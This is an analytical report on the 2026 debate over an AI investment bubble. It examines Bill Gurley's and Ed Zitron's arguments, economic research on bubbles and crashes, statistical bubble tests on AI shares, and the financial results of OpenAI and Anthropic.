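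A company has a stronger case for building if it believes much more capable AI is close. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion to build. The company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that such AI arrives soon, in which case the data centre would earn $600 billion. Otherwise the company could recover only $20 billion. The average return is $165 billion, so building is a good bet, even though the company sees a three-in-four chance of losing $80 billion.

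These numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains how sensible executives could create what Gurley would call a bubble. If several companies bet on the same event, they will probably lose together. If the event happens, they will share the winnings, so each should expect less than $600 billion.

The bet also looks much worse to a lender. Someone who lends the whole $100 billion at 10% gets back $110 billion at most, however well the AI turns out, and only $20 billion in the more likely case. A shareholder may accept those odds, but a lender who understood them would refuse. Companies can therefore safely act on this argument only with their own profits or shareholders' money, but many now borrow.

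### Zitron's case that AI can never pay

Ed Zitron, a publicist and podcaster who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, began looking into OpenAI's finances in late 2023 and was among the first to call AI a bubble. He sells a premium version, largely about AI companies' finances, for $70 a year, so he too has a business that depends on his view. In *AI Had Better Work Out* (Zitron, 2026), he describes the boom as hundreds of billions invested "to make single-digit billions of dollars maybe, some day".

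Gurley doubts that AI companies can become profitable before their money runs out. Zitron thinks they lose money on every customer, even before the cost of training the next model. "I don't think a single one of them is profitable in inference," he said in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025). If that were true, growth would increase their losses.

Zitron's main evidence in 2026 was the low price of subscriptions relative to the tokens they allowed. In the spring, he wrote in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* that subscribers could use $8 to $13.50 worth of tokens for every dollar they paid. By June his figures were higher. DSHR's Blog quotes him as saying that a $200 monthly subscription allowed $8,000 worth of tokens at Anthropic and $14,000 worth at OpenAI, or 40 and 70 times the price.

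These figures value tokens at the price the labs charge business customers, which may be well above what the tokens cost to produce. The research firm SemiAnalysis assumed that the price was four times the cost, which DSHR's Blog found implausible. If SemiAnalysis is right, a customer who used the full $8,000 would cost Anthropic $2,000 and pay it $200, but Anthropic would break even if the average subscriber used a tenth of the allowance. Gyms similarly make money from members who seldom come. Zitron rejects the comparison because the cost of serving an AI subscriber can vary wildly, while a gym's costs are fairly steady. Testing his claim requires the average use and the true cost of a token, and he has neither. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion over five months of 2025 and spent $4 billion on inference. That is evidence against his claim, though OpenAI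 had many other costs.

Zitron's second claim is that customers will not pay the full price. He cites Microsoft, which announced in the spring that GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, would charge by use from 1 June because the old plan was "no longer sustainable". Anthropic raised its estimate of what an average developer spends on Claude Code from $6 to $13 a day, and said 90% of developers spend less than $30 a day. Zitron multiplies $30 by 21 working days a month and 12 months to get $7,560 a year for one developer, or $75,600 for a team of ten.

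Nine in ten developers would spend about that much or less, and the average is less than half of it. Anthropic's range of $150 to $250 a month is $1,800 to $3,000 a year. The upper figure is only 2% of a $150,000 salary, so a small gain in a developer's output would cover it. Zitron doubts that companies can measure any gain.

Some customers have been shocked by their bills. One customer quoted by DSHR's Blog said spending rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic began charging by the token. *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders as Rising Interest Rates Dampen* (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, 2026) reports that in October, payments data from the company Ramp showed spending on tokens levelling out. That fits Zitron's prediction better than Horowitz's forecast of nearly 1,000% growth, although use can rise while spending stays flat if prices are falling.

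Zitron and a16z start from nearly the same figure for the industry's revenue. In the summer, Zitron's *AI Is Getting Way Too Expensive* cited an estimate of about $110 billion over twelve months, including what OpenAI and Anthropic pay for cloud computing. Zitron called this tiny, since OpenAI alone had raised $122 billion in March. a16z's Verdiyan marvelled that AI had reached $100 billion in four years, when SaaS needed 15. Both points are valid, since Verdiyan was describing how fast revenue has grown and Zitron how large the spending is.

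His third claim concerns debt. On 1 December, in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, Zitron (2026) put the obligations of the big technology companies and AI labs at a little over $4.6 trillion. He added three sums:

- more than $3 trillion that the Federal Reserve reports for the hyperscalers and their suppliers outside their balance sheets, of which about $1 trillion is leases that have not begun and $2 trillion is guarantees and contracts they must pay whether or not they use them;
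- $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, of which it cannot cancel $435 billion;
- $718 billion that OpenAI has promised to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

The total is a poor measure of what could be lost. Most of it is future spending rather than borrowed money, and Anthropic can cancel about half its share. It also includes separate commitments that the same money can meet. If OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing, Microsoft can use that money to pay the lease on the data centre. But if OpenAI stops paying, Microsoft still owes the rent, so Zitron's warning is worth taking seriously. He notes that OpenAI supplied $24.1 billion of Microsoft's roughly $34 billion in AI revenue in its 2026 financial year.

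Zitron does not accept that more computing will fix any of this. In *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, published in Where's Your Ed At in March, he mocks the idea that "these companies need more compute, and then something will happen". Jassy's evidence suggests that more computing would at least let Amazon serve customers it now turns away, but Zitron disputes whether it could do so at a profit.

### Would anything useful survive a crash?

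Zitron does not think AI will follow railways and fibre, which stayed useful after their first owners lost their money. Investors who expect losses often take comfort from that history, but his January article is titled *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* (Zitron, 2026). He also dismisses Amazon Web Services and Uber as precedents. By his count, Amazon's cloud business burned about $68 billion in today's money over nine years and Uber about $33 billion, more than twice Gurley's figure for Uber. He told Bateman that Microsoft had probably spent over $100 billion on infrastructure for OpenAI alone. He argues that Uber was still selling the same ride when it raised its fares, whereas AI companies that charge by the token ask customers to use the product in a completely different way.

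Even after losses this large, a new owner might be able to run the business profitably. Chips make up a large part of the cost of inference, so someone who bought a bankrupt neocloud's chips for a tenth of what it had paid could rent them out for far less and still make a profit. Zitron would be right that no recovery would follow only if customers wouldn't pay enough to cover even the electricity, staff and upkeep. But chips wear out and go out of date much faster than railway track, so the new owner would have only a few years to benefit.

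Zitron also told Bateman in November 2025 that models were no longer improving and that "what we're seeing today is pretty much what they're always gonna be like". That was wrong. Jassy told Horowitz that six engineers working with AI had rebuilt the core of one of Amazon's AI services in 76 days, a job that would once have taken 40 people a year. Jassy sells AI, but even if the real gain is several times smaller than he claims, programmers are getting much more from AI than Zitron thought possible.

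Zitron's record on company finances is also mixed. He had insisted that OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2025 was "a mere $2.27 billion" and that other reporters had greatly inflated it. In June 2026 he obtained OpenAI's accounts, which contradicted him, as Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* pointed out. Garrison Lovely went further in Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* examined his claim that technology companies, among them Google and Microsoft, were pushing AI to revive a "dying ecosystem". But profit rose 15% in 2025 at Google's parent, Alphabet, and 21% at Microsoft.

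OpenAI still loses money. In 2025 it had $13 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, according to Prof G Media. Zitron was badly wrong about the revenue but right that the losses were huge.

### Gurley, Bezos and Altman

Gurley agrees with Horowitz that AI has real customers, but disagrees about the prices investors are paying and how fast companies are spending. Their views are closer than they seem, since a market can be short of computing this year and still have too many companies in it. Gurley also agrees with Zitron that companies often sell AI below cost, but disagrees about whether the losses can end. His comparison with Uber, which became profitable, and his praise for Anthropic in November are hard to reconcile with the idea that the product can never pay.

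Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman had conceded much of Gurley's case months before he spoke to CNBC. *Dizzying deal delirium* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) reports that on the same Friday in October 2025, Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, called the boom "kind of an industrial bubble", and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that "people will overinvest and lose money". Neither company slowed down. Amazon is spending $220 billion in 2026. When Altman spoke, OpenAI had recently agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, although it expected only $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

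Altman and Bezos risked little by admitting there is a bubble, because each could believe that other people's investors would take the losses. But both have strong reasons to deny it, so their admission is better evidence than another warning from a critic. It also doesn't contradict Horowitz's claim that AI is short of computing power, since Bezos was talking about an industrial bubble, the kind that leaves useful things behind.

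### The questions in dispute

Much of the argument depends on **whether AI labs can earn more than they spend**. Zitron says they lose money on their existing customers. Horowitz thinks they will become some of the most valuable companies in the world, and Gurley thinks one or two might, while most of their rivals fail. The labs' accounts can help settle this if they separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of training new models. Zitron has also said that it will be "closing time" if OpenAI or Anthropic moves all its subscribers to paying by the token, so a lab that did this and kept its customers would prove him wrong.

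**Whether data centres earn back their cost** is a separate question from whether AI labs make a profit, since a lab could become profitable by paying data centre owners less for computing. Sacks says he watches how long it takes to recover the price of the chips. Whether owners recover their costs depends on how long the chips stay useful, which the investor Michael Burry thinks companies overstate. Horowitz told *All-In* that chips were lasting longer than before, but at the launch of his infrastructure fund he also said that the next generation of equipment would make most existing data centres obsolete. Both may be true, in which case a data centre could become obsolete while its chips still work, which is a risk for owners who borrowed to build one.

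The remaining question is **whether lenders and investors will wait for the revenue**. Dave Vellante, an analyst at theCUBE Research, told SiliconANGLE that the bubble could burst if the capital ran out first, which is close to what Gurley expects. Patience found in November that investors were already more worried about how companies were paying for the build-out than about demand. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture investor and co-host of *All-In*, thinks the danger may have little to do with AI. He said that if the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 6%, every business that depends on borrowing cheaply would be in trouble, even if its AI was selling well. He advised Anthropic to accept half the valuation it wanted if that let it raise as much as $250 billion at once, enough to last the next three to five years.

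## How well bubbles can be recognised in advance

Gurley first warned in 2014 that start-up investors were taking too much risk. The crash he had in mind came in 2022, after technology shares had more than tripled. That record is one guide to how seriously to take his latest warning. Another is economists' research into what followed well over a hundred steep rises in share prices.

### The warnings of 2015 and 2016

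Fortune (2016) dated Gurley's first warning to about 2014. In March 2015, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, he gave a warning with a deadline. Fortune reported that he saw a "risk bubble" in Silicon Valley and "a complete absence of fear". "I do think you'll see some dead unicorns this year," he said. Unicorns are private companies valued at $1 billion or more.

He was right only on a generous reading. The online shop Fab.com, once a unicorn, sold itself that month for a tiny fraction of its old valuation, and smaller start-ups such as Homejoy and Secret closed. But new unicorns appeared much faster than old ones failed. A year later, Gurley quoted counts of more than 80 in early 2015 and 229 by January 2016. He had also worried that Facebook relied too heavily on advertising by venture-funded apps, but its revenue grew by more than half in 2016. He now has a similar worry that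 suppliers of computing fund their own customers.

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, stood at about 4,900 when he spoke in March 2015. It was briefly about 12% lower in February 2016, so someone who sold on his warning and bought back in those few weeks made a small gain. The index later reached about 16,000 in November 2021, then crashed to a low of about 10,200 in December 2022. Someone who moved $10,000 into cash when he spoke and waited for that crash would have missed a gain of almost $11,000, even if they bought back at the lowest point.

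Gurley was talking about private companies, though, and he judged some of those well. Asked which ones he wished he had backed, he named Airbnb and Slack. Airbnb, then reportedly raising money at a $20 billion valuation, went public at $47 billion in 2020. Slack had only recently reached $1 billion, and Salesforce later agreed to buy it for $27.7 billion. An investor who avoided every unicorn because of Gurley's general warning would have missed both.

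His fullest warning was *On the Road to Recap*, an essay he published on his blog, Above the Crowd, in April 2016. He estimated that start-ups were probably burning cash at five to ten times the 1999 rate. The companies had raised so much that their usual investors could hold no more, and those investors were now approaching family offices and sovereign wealth funds. He did not say when the boom would end, but he told these newcomers that it was "the fourteenth inning in a five-hour baseball game", that they were "the lender of last resort", and that buying now would be "an extremely risky move".

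The essay also explained how a company can hide a fall in its value. A new investor agrees to the high valuation the founder wants, but in return gets a guaranteed profit when the company lists, or the right to be paid before everyone else. The announced valuation stays high, but the employees' shares may be worth much less. Gurley advised founders to accept a lower valuation, break even on the cash they had, or go public instead.

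The money did not dry up. In the first quarter of 2016, no technology company backed by venture capital went public, but American venture firms raised about $13 billion, according to Quartz's *Silicon Valley’s unicorn fantasy is collapsing in on itself*. In the second quarter, start-up funding rose 27% to $22.3 billion, as Wieczner (2016), in *Uber and Snapchat Are Making Bill Gurley’s Unicorn Fears Come True*, reported. There were 8% fewer deals, and unicorns took about 40% of the money. The headline is hard to square with those figures, because the largest companies were finding money easier to raise. By 2018 American venture investment had passed its peak of 2000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *What’s Behind Technological Hype?*

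Investors became more careful about price. Fenwick's *Unicorn Survey* found that the median unicorn raising money in 2014 had increased its valuation by 109% since its previous round. That increase fell to 92% in 2015 and 30% in 2016, although the average round grew from $239 million in 2015 to $425 million in 2016.

The essay looks best when judged by how the investors it addressed fared. In June 2016, two months after it appeared, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund put $3.5 billion into Uber at about $49 a share. Gurley, who sat on Uber's board at the time, had warned exactly this kind of investor. In January 2018 the Japanese group SoftBank bought Uber shares for about $33, and in 2019 Uber went public at $45. An investor who followed Gurley's advice and waited could have paid a third less within two years.

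### The remarks of 2022 and 2023

By the autumn of 2022 the crash had arrived and Gurley had changed his tone. He called it the best time in 15 years to start a company, according to a headline of 30 September on Fortune's page *Bill Gurley*. It was his best-timed remark, and because he was judging the present, he didn't have to predict when anything would happen. The Nasdaq was within 4% of its low and more than doubled by the end of 2025. He was lucky that OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, but a founder who had taken his advice was well placed to use it.

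In May 2023 he told Mathews that venture capital would always boom and bust, because the business is easy for investors to enter and hard to leave. He had once pictured the cycle as a smooth wave, but now drew it as a sawtooth, in which people take on a little more risk each year and then suddenly become cautious. He expected the bankruptcies to take several years, and closures of American start-ups rose in 2023 and 2024.

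Gurley made an exception for AI, which "everybody wants to fund" at any price, though he doubted it would rescue the other start-ups. He did not tell anyone to stay away from AI, but a reader who did so because investors would pay any price would have missed OpenAI's rise from a valuation of about $29 billion that spring to $500 billion in October 2025.

Gurley was about five years early on the crash, as he admitted, but he was good at spotting who was overpaying. He also turned optimistic when prices were low, which counts in his favour because warnings from forecasters who predict disaster every year carry no information.

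### What Uber's survival shows

Gurley compared the AI labs' losses with the $2 billion a year that Uber once burned. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, 14 years after it began, but that does not by itself show that his anxiety was misplaced then or is now.

A director can be anxious about a company without predicting that it will fail. If Uber had a 60% chance of surviving, a director should have been very worried, even though survival was the most likely outcome. Nobody can tell from one outcome whether the true chance was 60% or 95%.

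Other ride-hailing companies burned through investors' money and failed. Sidecar, which offered rides in private cars before Uber did, closed at the end of 2015, and Juno closed in 2019. People who want to reassure investors compare AI labs with Uber, because it succeeded, rather than with Sidecar. If ten companies lose huge sums and two survive, the odds of survival were one in five, even though both survivors can tell an inspiring story about their losses.

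Uber also had ways to stop losing money. Its chief executive said in 2016 that it was losing $1 billion a year in China, about half the cash burn Gurley remembers. That summer it gave its Chinese business to its rival Didi in return for a stake in the company. It later left South-East Asia on similar terms, sold its self-driving unit and raised fares. An AI lab that stopped training new models would also cut its costs sharply, but it might lose its customers to a lab that kept training them.

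A company's survival doesn't show whether investors paid too much for it, either. Benchmark invested in Uber early and made a fortune. The Saudi fund paid $49 a share, and when the shares passed $90 in 2025, it had earned about 7% a year over nine years. The Nasdaq roughly quadrupled over the same period. In his essay, Gurley accepted that winners such as Uber would probably create more value than all the failed unicorns lost, but he argued that most people own shares in one or two companies and can't buy the whole group.

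### What follows a steep rise

The economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for his work on markets, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested this in *Bubbles for Fama*. They found 40 cases in American data from 1926 to 2014 in which an industry's share prices had at least doubled in two years and beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a case as a crash if the industry's shares fell at least 40% from a peak within the next two years. They did the same for 107 cases from 31 other countries.

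| Rise over two years, both in total and above the market | American cases that crashed | International cases that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period, whatever the rise | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

A steep rise is a warning sign, but Fama was also largely right. After doubling, the 40 American industries rose by another 7% on average in the next year and were back at their doubled level after two. The 21 that crashed lost 42% over those two years, while the other 19 gained 46%. Health care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for three years.

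Even correct warnings tend to come early. In the cases that crashed, prices peaked about six months after Greenwood and colleagues would have issued a warning, and had risen another 30% on average by then. They found it almost impossible to beat the market over one year by selling. Over two years, a seller could do better by also looking at how prices had risen. Crashes were more likely when the rise was speeding up, prices had become more volatile, many companies were issuing shares, and young companies had risen most. Sellers did best by holding safe assets rather than other shares, because the whole market tended to fall too. These results make the strategy look a little better than it was, because the researchers already knew which signs had worked. The 40 cases also overlap, and four of them belong to the dot-com boom.

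They found that sales growth did not help to distinguish the American industries that crashed from those that didn't, because sales had grown fast in nearly all of them. An industry in a bubble usually has fast-growing sales, so the AI labs' extraordinary revenue growth, which investors often cite as evidence that AI is different, does not set it apart. The share issues, on the other hand, are close to Gurley's complaint about money pouring in.

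These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much weight to give Gurley's warning. An industry has a 14% chance of crashing in any two years. If he would warn before nine in ten crashes, but also in six in ten quiet periods, his warning would raise that chance to about 20%. Those rates are guesses, but the second can't be very low, because he warned for years after 2014 without a crash. If the industry's shares had doubled and beaten the market by the required margin, the chance would be 53%. His warning is therefore some evidence of a crash, but the rise in share prices is much stronger evidence. Private companies have no such price record, so his boardroom experience is more useful there.

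### Technologies that never had a bubble

Greenwood and colleagues started from steep rises in price, so they could not say how often a new technology causes such a rise. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch instead studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, then tested their conclusions on 30 later ones. Radio had a great boom and bust. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Insulin, the laser and polyester had no such boom. Other researchers examined 51 innovations of the 19th and 20th centuries and found bubbles around 37. Gurley's claim that a real technological wave always brings bubble-like behaviour is therefore too strong, though "usually" may be fair.

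Goldfarb and Kirsch found that bubbles were more likely when nobody knew which businesses would profit, when people could buy shares in companies devoted to the new technology, when there was an exciting story to tell, and when inexperienced investors were buying. Electric lighting shows how much inexperienced investors can matter. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with arc lamps in 1879. A small circle of rich local businessmen financed his company and others like it, the shares rarely changed hands, and no bubble formed. In London, small investors could buy shares in Brush's British company, whose lamps were the same, and pay up to two weeks later. A bubble in electric lighting formed there in the spring of 1882.

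AI fits all four conditions. It is unclear whether the labs, the cloud companies or their customers will keep most of the profit. Shares in companies such as CoreWeave rise and fall with demand for AI chips. The stories told about AI are very exciting, and small investors are buying into private labs through the special-purpose vehicles that Gurley warned about. But Goldfarb and Kirsch say only that the conditions make a bubble more likely, and one chapter of their book ends with technologies that met the conditions but had no bubble.

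They also separate a bubble from a reasonable bet that went wrong. In 1879 the Bell telephone company struggled to sell its shares at $50. Then its strongest rival, Western Union, agreed to leave the telephone business, and within months the shares sold for $600. Investors had good reason to think the company was suddenly worth far more, even though the price chart looks irrational.

### Booms without foolish investors

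In a 2009 paper, the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed how the shares of a new industry could soar and then crash even if every investor was rational.

Part of the explanation is that uncertainty about growth makes a share more valuable. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $1 per share next year and they want a return of 10%. If they know that the payment will grow by 5% a year forever, the share is worth $1 divided by the difference between 10% and 5%, or $20. Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The share is worth $12.50 in the first case and $50 in the second, so investors should pay up to $31.25, even though average growth is still 5%. If growth turns out to be 2%, the price falls by 60%, even though $31.25 was a reasonable price given what investors knew.

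The other part concerns risk. While a technology is small, investors can limit this risk by owning many other things. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they demand a higher return. If they want 12% instead of 10%, the $20 share falls to about $14, even though they expect the same profits. Technologies that fail never reach this stage, so the pattern appears in the ones that changed the world, and people recognise it only afterwards.

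This theory predicts that prices should start to fall while expected profits are still rising. It doesn't explain the dot-com crash very well, because profits fell sharply along with prices. It is still a useful caution about AI, because a 50% fall in AI shares would look like the reset Gurley expects but would not prove that speculators had caused the boom.

### Bubble tests on AI shares

Statisticians test for a bubble by estimating an equation in which today's price equals a constant, plus δ times yesterday's price, plus a few terms for recent changes and random noise. If δ is 1, the price wanders randomly, but if δ is above 1, each rise makes the next one larger and the price grows explosively, which suggests a bubble.

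Large price swings can make such tests give false results, and AI shares swing a great deal. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) built a version that allows for this and applied it to 12 large technology and chip companies. An older test found bubbles in 11 of them between 2022 and 2026, while the new test found bubbles in six. Three of those bubbles, in Alphabet and the chip makers TSMC and Micron, had begun in the autumn of 2025 and were still going when the data ended in early 2026. Sarkar and Wells found no bubble in the Nasdaq as a whole.

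Sarkar and Wells's result for Nvidia shows how little their method may help an investor. They date the stock's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 and consider it the method's clearest success. Yet by November 2024 the shares had reached $147, more than at any time during the supposed bubble. The test uses only prices, so it can't distinguish a speculative surge from a rise driven by profits that keep beating expectations.

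In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated stock markets in which a new technology raised dividends for some years and there was no bubble. A bubble test that central banks use should have given a false alarm in 5% of the simulations. It gave one in 93% to 100% of them, because investors who correctly foresee faster growth also make prices accelerate.

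They then used productivity, spending on information technology and patents to estimate how much of the real rise in prices technology could explain, and tested the rest for a bubble. They still found one in the dot-com boom, from December 1999 to March 2000. They found none in the index during the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, though signs of one remained in Tesla and Apple. Sarkar and Wells had found no lasting bubble in Apple, so the methods give different results on which companies show signs of a bubble.

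This is weaker evidence against Gurley than it seems. He thinks companies are spending too much on AI, but the adjustment treats spending on technology as a sign of real value. If speculation pays for a data centre, the adjustment counts that data centre as part of the reason for the high share price. Chen and colleagues accept that a boom can distort their measures in this way, and say finding no bubble does not rule out speculation.

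None of these tests covers privately held companies, which were Gurley's main concern in March. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) reviewed the evidence for each part of the industry separately. They thought Nvidia and the other big suppliers had earnings to support much of their value, but saw signs of a bubble in privately owned labs, AI applications with thin profits and speculative data centre projects. Their conclusion is close to Gurley's view, but it rests more on judgement than on a statistical test.

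### A warning that could fail

In March 2015 Gurley said "this year", so anyone could check his prediction by December. The 2016 essay and the CNBC interview gave no deadline, so a year without a crash can't prove them wrong. An undated forecast also becomes more likely to come true as time passes, and someone who knew nothing about AI could predict a crash "one day" and would probably be right. If an industry has a 14% chance of crashing in any two-year period, independent of earlier periods, it has a 78% chance of crashing at least once in 20 years.

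Gurley came closest to a date when he told Bilyeu in May 2026 that a correction might take another five years. A version of his warning that could fail would say that by 31 May 2031:

- a broad index of AI shares will have fallen at least 40% from its peak within two years;
- Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta will together have spent less on capital projects in one calendar year than in the year before;
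- of the 40 AI start-ups with the largest losses in March 2026, at least 20 will have closed or sold themselves for less than their investors put in;
- in the year before the shares began to fall, OpenAI and Anthropic will together have spent more cash than they took in from customers.

Gurley has not agreed to these terms, and the thresholds are debatable. The 40% comes from Greenwood and colleagues, and the 40 start-ups come from Gurley's remark that 30 or 40 companies could not all become profitable. The list leaves out private companies' announced valuations because Gurley's 2016 essay showed how easily a company can prop up its own.

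The first three conditions describe the reset, and the last tests Gurley's explanation that spending would outrun revenue. He should get only modest credit for a crash in share prices alone, because an ordinary industry has roughly a 30% chance of such a crash over five years.

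## Whether AI labs can earn more than they spend

When Gurley spoke to CNBC in March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both spending more to run their businesses than customers paid them. HSBC had estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030. According to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), Anthropic had finished 2025 taking in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing.

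By December, OpenAI was burning cash much faster than it had planned and was struggling to raise more. Anthropic had collected more cash from its business than it had spent running it, and investors had just given it more than $100 billion.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. In 2025 it had spent $2.60, according to the audited figures in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The business had become slightly more efficient but much bigger, and its loss for the quarter was two and a half times the quarterly average for 2025. Close to half of OpenAI's spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, which owns part of the company.

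An operating loss differs from cash burn because it includes pay in shares, which uses no cash. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

In March, analysts expected OpenAI to burn $280 billion by 2030. OpenAI's July presentation gave almost the same figure, $278 billion over the five years from 2026. If OpenAI burns $45 billion of that in 2026, $233 billion remains for the next four years. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a source who said the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which probably means cash and investments. OpenAI would then need about $103 billion more by the end of 2030. That is half of HSBC's estimate, largely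 because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. But if cash burn over those four years also exceeded the projection by 80%, the company would need almost $290 billion.

Revenue has been the bigger disappointment. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. OpenAI had hoped for about a quarter more. People inside the company partly blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

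OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the $50 billion figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that the company adds revenue from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use over a year, so part of the figure is a forecast. Four quarters like the third would bring in only $40 billion. Growth may explain much of the difference, because sales rose by about half between the second and third quarters and would have been higher at the end of September than in July.

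OpenAI expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. Its sales in November were a little over $4 billion, and it would have to average $8.75 billion a month in 2027 to meet the forecast. At a constant growth rate, sales would have to rise 11% every month that year. They grew faster than that over the summer, then stopped growing for two months.

The company told Forlini that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that it was also focusing on cybersecurity products, which it sells as Daybreak. It called this an "increasingly diversified business" at a very early stage. It gave no amounts, and the doubling doesn't explain the two flat months because it came before them.

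Advertising could still make a large difference. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom pay little or nothing. If advertisers paid $20 a year to reach each user, OpenAI would gain $20 billion, or half the cash it expects to burn in 2027. On a podcast summarised by SaaStr, the venture investor Rory O'Driscoll thought this business might come close to Google's consumer business over a decade, but OpenAI needs the money sooner.

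OpenAI has cut its latest funding round to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and given investors more time to decide. One investor in both labs told the Financial Times that "they do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Two others thought OpenAI might have to list its shares at a lower valuation unless the mood improved quickly.

### How long the cash would last

A burn of $45 billion a year is $3.75 billion a month, more than 22 times the rate that worried Gurley at Uber. At $3.75 billion a month, $20 billion would last a little over five months, and the $130 billion that OpenAI reportedly holds would last almost three years.

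Both answers assume that the burn stays the same, but the burn is spending minus revenue, two larger numbers that are both changing. For example, a lab that takes in $50 billion a year and spends $95 billion burns $45 billion.

| What happens each month | $20 billion lasts | $130 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and spending stay the same | 5 months | 35 months |
| Revenue grows 5%, spending stays the same | 7 months | Indefinitely: the lab breaks even in the 14th month, after burning $25 billion |
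| Revenue and spending both grow 5% | Under 5 months | 20 months |

Revenue grows equally fast in the second and third cases, but that growth saves the lab from running out of money in the second and makes it run out sooner in the third. Fast sales growth alone therefore doesn't show that AI companies are safe, because their safety also depends on what the growth costs.

OpenAI's plan for 2027 is closer to the third case than the second. It expects $70 billion more revenue but only $5 billion less burn, so its spending would rise by about $65 billion. If revenue fell 20% short of the forecast, as it did in November, and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $61 billion instead of $40 billion. It could cut its spending, but it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

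OpenAI's bank balance is unlikely to reach zero, because almost three years of cash gives the company time to raise prices, drop products or accept a lower valuation. The trip in Gurley's phrase "we trip and run out of money" could be a funding round that fails while the company still has plenty in the bank, because investors refuse to fund its next few years. OpenAI's difficulty in raising $20 billion is an early sign of such trouble, though it raised six times as much in the spring.

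### How Anthropic lost $104 billion and gained cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). But it took in $6.6 billion more in cash than it paid out to run its business during those months, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's prospectus.

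Most of the loss, $94.3 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares. Suppose a lender invests $1 billion in a note that converts into 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. If the shares rise to $400, the note is worth $4 billion. The company treats the note as a debt until the lender converts it, so it has to record the $3 billion increase as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash.

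Anthropic's loss was so large because investors raised their valuation of the company from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Once lenders convert their notes, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. That costs those shareholders, but it doesn't make the company run out of cash sooner. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the first version of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the notes already converted in practice. OpenAI's accounts show a similar gap between its 2025 net loss of $60.4 billion and its operating loss of $20.9 billion.

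| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow from operations | +$6.6 billion | Cash received minus cash paid to run the business |
| Adjusted operating profit | About +$4.2 billion | Operating result without pay in shares, donation charges and similar items |
| Operating loss | −$1.3 billion | Revenue minus all the costs of running the business |
| Net loss | −$104.0 billion | Everything, including the revalued notes |

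The operating loss is the fairest measure of whether the business covers its costs. Pay in shares should count as a cost because employees would want more cash without it, though companies like to leave it out because it uses no cash. There is a better case for leaving out donations. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts to charity, which cost it $2 billion in the third quarter, more than three times its operating loss of $567 million. Without the donations, but still counting pay in shares, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion that quarter.

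The quarter was still worse than the one before, when Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the second quarter, and that the adjusted operating margin, the adjusted profit as a share of revenue, fell from 19% to 15%. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it had spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing ordered years ahead. If the short-term computing cost about 13% more, the extra would equal the whole $567 million operating loss.

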